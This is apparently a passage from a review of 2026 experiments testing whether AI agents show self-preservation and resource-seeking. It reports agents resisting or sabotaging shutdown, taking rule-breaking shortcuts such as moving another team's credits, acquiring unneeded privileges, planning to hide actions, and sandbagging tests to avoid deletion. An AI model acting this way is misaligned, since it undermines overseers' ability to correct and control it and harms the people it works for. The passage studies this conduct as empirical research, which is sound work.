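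These objections don't affect the results for inclusion and interiority, because their proofs don't use symmetry. An agent that cares only about final outcomes never strictly prefers a set of lotteries to a larger set that contains it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers the larger set. These are universal predictions in the earlier sense, and they hold however training selects goals. The results for the permuted definitions do depend on symmetry, because there the larger set contains different outcomes, and training may have taught the agent to prefer the ones in the smaller set.

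Training can also affect how much an agent wants power without changing which outcomes it ranks highest. An agent that can already secure nearly all its possible utility has little to gain from absolute power. Forethought's proposal to make AI systems risk-averse about resources is meant to produce agents of this kind.

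## Experiments on self-preservation and resource-seeking in AI agents

Researchers can study how often actual AI systems protect themselves or gather resources by giving language models tools, such as a command line, and putting them in situations where staying on or taking extra resources would be useful. This is more direct than counting possible goals, which can't establish how often either behavior occurs.

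Such experiments can provide evidence on whether the behaviours on Bostrom's list are common, and on whether an agent does more of them when they become more useful to it or have fewer drawbacks. The law of demand and Topkis's theorem imply the second claim for any agent that weighs benefits against drawbacks, and it could be true even if the behaviours were rare.

An agent that resists being switched off may be treating survival as a means to a goal, or it may be imitating stories about machines that resist. An agent that complies may have nothing to gain from resisting, or training may have given it a strong aversion to disobeying. Changing the experimental conditions can help separate these explanations. An agent that values survival as a means should stop resisting when survival no longer serves its goal. An imitator's behavior should change with the wording of the scenario, and an agent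 with a strong enough aversion to disobeying should obey even if it fails its task as a result.

### A shortcut under eight conditions

In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko built seven computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is running out of cloud credits, and the agent can request an extension or take credits from another team. In another, the agent's machine will soon shut down, and the agent can ask for more time or interfere with the shutdown. Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The researchers scored the runs mainly by checking the state of the computer afterwards. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent).

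Suppose an agent values finishing its task at *V* and attaches a cost *c* to using the shortcut, which includes any dislike of breaking rules. If it finishes with probability *q* by the approved procedure and *s* by the shortcut, it takes the shortcut when

(*s* − *q*)·*V* > *c*.

The table compares this rule's predictions with the results. In the baseline condition, the rules forbid the shortcut, the approved procedure works and nothing suggests that anyone is watching. Agents took the shortcut in 4 of the 210 baseline runs.

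| Condition | Compared with | Predicted change | Observed change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved procedure blocked | Baseline | Up | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | Up | +6.2 |
| Rules vague | Baseline | Up | +4.8 |
| Agent watched | Baseline | Down | About +1.0 |
| Success critical | Baseline | Little or none | 0.0 |
| Threat to the agent's existence added | Success critical | Unclear | −0.5 |
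| Shortcut permitted but useless | Shortcut permitted | Down | −7.6 |

Blocking the approved procedure reduces *q* to zero. Permission and vague rules lower *c*, and making the shortcut useless removes any gain from it. All four changes had effects in the predicted direction.

Watching the agent should raise *c* and so reduce shortcuts, but the published totals imply 6 shortcuts among the watched runs and 4 at baseline. A difference of two runs could easily be chance, and with only 4 shortcuts at baseline, the number could not have fallen by much.

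The rule predicts the result for critical stakes, although that result looks like a failure of the theory. Agents completed 98.9 per cent of their tasks when the approved procedure was open, so the shortcut could hardly improve their chances. Multiplying a gain close to zero by a larger *V* makes little difference. A better test would raise the stakes while blocking the approved procedure, but none of the eight conditions did both.

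The agents took shortcuts in 17 runs when the shortcut was useful and in 1 when it was useless, although permission was the same in both conditions. This is the best evidence that they were using shortcuts as a means to an end. A review of the transcripts also supports this interpretation. In 74 of the 83 cases where the transcript supported the score, the agent had tried the approved procedure first, and it usually turned to the shortcut after that procedure stalled. Imitation could still play some part, since people also take shortcuts when the proper route fails.

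Agents also appeared strongly averse to breaking rules. Even when the approved procedure was blocked, they did not take the shortcut in 82 per cent of runs, and usually failed the task. When the credits ran short, for example, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped, while GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut under any condition.

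Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, so the average effects describe them better than they describe the other eight models. In a follow-up with these two, the researchers blocked the approved procedure again and saw shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the agent of the policy, stating the specific rule, and letting the agent finish by reporting that the task was blocked each cut this to 4 of 18.

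Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. Several of the shortcuts they report involve neither survival nor resources, and every agent had the same kind of goal, which was to finish an assigned task.

### Shutdown requests during a task

If agents resist shutdown only to finish their work, they should stop resisting when the work loses its value. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted shutdown requests into records of agents working on programming tasks and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. In 63,000 tests across three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of the time.

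The requests came in six versions. In all three sets, agents resisted least when the message said that the task had been cancelled and that nobody would use their changes. In recorded conversations with software developers, models ignored or refused this message 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for a bare order to stop. Neither message mentioned switching the agent off, so a concern for survival would not obviously explain the difference. But the cancellation message gave a reason for stopping, which may also have helped.

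Models sometimes resisted shutdown because they doubted who was asking. When they couldn't check who sent a request, Claude Fable 5's rate of resistance on one set of tasks rose from zero to 23 per cent. But it stopped for only 1 of 32 false requests that the researchers had planted in its working files, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. A model can therefore score well on obeying shutdown requests partly because it obeys requests from anyone. Doubt doesn't explain every case, since some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and kept working anyway.

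An earlier experiment found far more resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, 2026) reports that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in that environment and found that it resisted because it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. The model stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

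Google DeepMind's explanation weakens the case that Gemini valued survival for its own sake, but it is compatible with instrumental convergence, which concerns survival as a means to other goals. The experiment leaves open whether a model would protect itself when it had no unfinished task.

### Decisions about the agent itself

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents for self-preservation in *SURVAIVAL*, using 142 scenarios in which a simulated human hands an agent a decision about its own future. In one, an agent working as a hospital's pharmacy assistant must report faults in its own dose checks, although the report will lead to its removal. Across 15 models, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of episodes, with rates ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 per cent of the episodes with self-preservation, the human did not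 get the outcome they needed.

Agents resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69 per cent of episodes. Of all the results in these experiments, this one comes closest to Bostrom's prediction about resources. Resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine types of decision.

Twelve of the scenarios had versions that each changed one condition. In the original versions, agents resisted and blocked the needed outcome in 24 per cent of episodes. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to or removed from this rate. The last two columns cover all resistance, sorted by the reason the agent gave.

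| Change | Outcome blocked | Agent cites its own fate | Agent cites the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction replaces permanent deletion | −12 | −7 | 0 |
| Others can cover the agent's work | −8 | 0 | −6 |
| The step happens unless the agent stops it | −8 | +9 | −3 |
| The human asks for each check in turn | −7 | 0 | −6 |
| The human puts people at risk first | −7 | +1 | −6 |
| The text exaggerates the consequences | −6 | −1 | −4 |
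| A better successor is available | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| An outside reviewer will see the log | −4 | 0 | −3 |

Most of the signs in the first column fit an agent that weighs costs and benefits. The agent blocks the outcome less often when it has less to lose, when the work can continue without it, and when resisting requires an active step. The last two effects in that column are too small to distinguish from chance.

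The other columns suggest that the agents had two motives. Replacing deletion with restriction reduced only the resistance they justified by their own fate, and covering the agent's work reduced only the resistance they justified by the task. Stated reasons can be misleading, but we would not expect them to track the conditions this closely if they were unrelated to the agents' motives.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that required the same decision. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score meant their deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no consequences. This difference is harder to explain as loyalty to a task. In another pair, however, agents bent the rules of a cost cut to save an ordinary tool at least as often as to save themselves, so part of what looks like self-preservation is reluctance to remove anything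 useful.

Imitation remains a serious possibility, because stories about an agent that learns it is about to be deleted are familiar. But exaggerating the consequences into a disaster reduced resistance, whereas a model acting out a drama might have resisted more. In reasoning records from three models, gpt-oss-120b mentioned survival in 4 per cent of episodes when it faced restriction instead of deletion, compared with 45 to 67 per cent under the other conditions. Qwen3.8-27B kept returning to its assigned goal and planning to hide its actions, which the researchers think looks more like playing a role.

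### The price of keeping the old system

An agent that values staying in use should still accept replacement once keeping it means giving up enough performance. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, varied how much better the replacement performed. They asked each of 23 models whether to upgrade a system, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed replacement, with the same performance figures. A model showed bias if it recommended keeping the old system when it played that system, but installing the new one when it played the replacement.

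Rates of bias ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40 per cent. Bias fell as the replacement's advantage grew, which the law of demand would predict for an agent willing to accept a limited loss to stay in use. In one model, calling the replacement a fine-tuned version of the existing system reduced the rate from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent. This also fits Bostrom's argument, since a successor with similar goals would advance many of the old system's goals.

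The experiment does less to rule out imitation. A model told that it is one of two rival products may simply argue for its own side, as an advocate would, and that argument becomes harder to make as the other product improves. Qwen3-8B's bias fell from 85.6 to 41.6 per cent when it reasoned before answering. If the bias came from a considered plan to survive, more time to think should not have weakened it so much, unless the model also realised it was being tested.

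A low self-preservation score is also ambiguous, because a model could get one by deferring without weighing the evidence. In a version of the test with real product names and published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some with worse published results. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made it too deferential.

### Routine work as a system administrator

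The experiments described so far confronted the agent with a shutdown, a shortcut or a replacement. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) instead gave seven models ordinary Linux administration tasks and looked for power-seeking that the tasks didn't require, such as acquiring unnecessary privileges or hiding changes. A model judge flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags. Corrected estimates of the power-seeking rate ranged from 0 to 5.56 per cent across the models. When the researchers told a model to acquire privileges and persist, the judge flagged every run, so it probably didn't miss obvious cases in the ordinary tasks.

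Some agents were also warned that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests. Before correction, the rate of power-seeking was 2.00 per cent without the warning and 1.00 per cent with it. When both groups were also told that someone would review their work for shortcuts, the rate was 2.14 per cent with or without the warning.

This is weak evidence against a survival motive, because the warning made passing tests more useful but did not make extra privileges more useful. Claude Opus 4.6 responded much as an optimising agent would. Under the warning, it returned far more often to repair tasks it had failed, and its stated aim was to get above 70 per cent.

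The highest estimate, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly reflects confusion. The model could see a list of upcoming tasks and sometimes started the next one unasked, guessing from its name what it involved. Azarm and colleagues concluded that some of the behaviour their judge had flagged was hallucination. But their estimates leave out refusals to abandon a task after a security alert, which they scored separately. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70 per cent, usually because they doubted the alert was genuine.

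### Why the rates differ

Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in three of these experiments, and its results show how little a single rate means.

| Experiment | Behaviour counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biyani and colleagues, request can be checked | Failing to stop | 0 to 1.1% |
| Biyani and colleagues, request can't be checked | Failing to stop | 4.0 to 6.7% |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Taking the shortcut | 16.7% |
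| Zhang and colleagues | Objecting to, delaying or blocking a decision | 64% |

Much of this variation comes from differences between the scenarios. The shutdown requests interrupted ordinary programming work, so they give a better idea of how often a model resists in normal use. The SURVAIVAL scenarios began with every condition set to encourage resistance, which makes them better for finding out what causes it.

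The measured rate also depends on what counts as self-preservation. SURVAIVAL includes agents that protest but then comply, and agents that hand a delegated decision back to the human. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back in 43 per cent of its cases, which some users would consider appropriate. Counting only episodes in which the outcome did not happen would lower the overall rate from 26.4 to about 18 per cent.

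A judge can also change the result. In SysAdmin, human reviewers rejected about a fifth of the cases the judge flagged. The two model judges in SURVIVAL agreed on 96 per cent of episodes, but they could have made the same mistakes. Fixed rules can produce errors too. In *Instrumental Choices*, the transcripts didn't support 3 of the 86 shortcuts.

Prompts can matter more than any of these. Elstner describes a study of scheming in four realistic settings, where the usual rate was near zero except for one Gemini model, which reached 3 per cent in one setting. Prompts written to encourage agency and goal-directedness could raise the rate sharply, but prompts taken from real products rarely did. This suggests that some high rates reflect how a model behaves when given an unusually single-minded role.

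*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 earlier studies and rates the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the level of risk. None of the studies gave strong grounds for generalising to real deployments, and the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

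### Whether reinforcement learning raises the behaviour

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for achieving results, so it might teach the model to value whatever helps achieve them. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*. They took 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive points in its training, and gave each the same 76 questions about behaviours such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted conduct. GPT-4o judged the answers.

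The model gave answers of the predicted kind to 25.0 per cent of questions after learning from example responses, and to 38.2 per cent after further training on preferred and rejected answers. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the rate rose to 46.1 per cent at step 200, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. The rise amounts to six questions and could be chance, but the fall is much larger. In a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5 per cent after the first stage of training to 22.4 per cent at the end.

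These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes such behaviour more common. They are weaker evidence about the model's preferences, because it only wrote answers and could not act on them. Some questions also encouraged the behaviour. In one, about running a climate conference, the model was told to include steps that people might not immediately notice, so it could have been following instructions when it gave a suspicious answer. The two judges agreed on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak.

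Alparslan and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, about 750 words. If the later versions reasoned at greater length, some answers may have been cut off before reaching a plan.

The reward may explain the decline better than any change in the model's goals. This kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems. An agent gains little on such problems by surviving longer or acquiring resources, so an optimising agent would have no reason to learn these behaviours. Training on long tasks, where an agent could earn more reward by continuing to run or obtaining more computing power, would test the prediction more directly.
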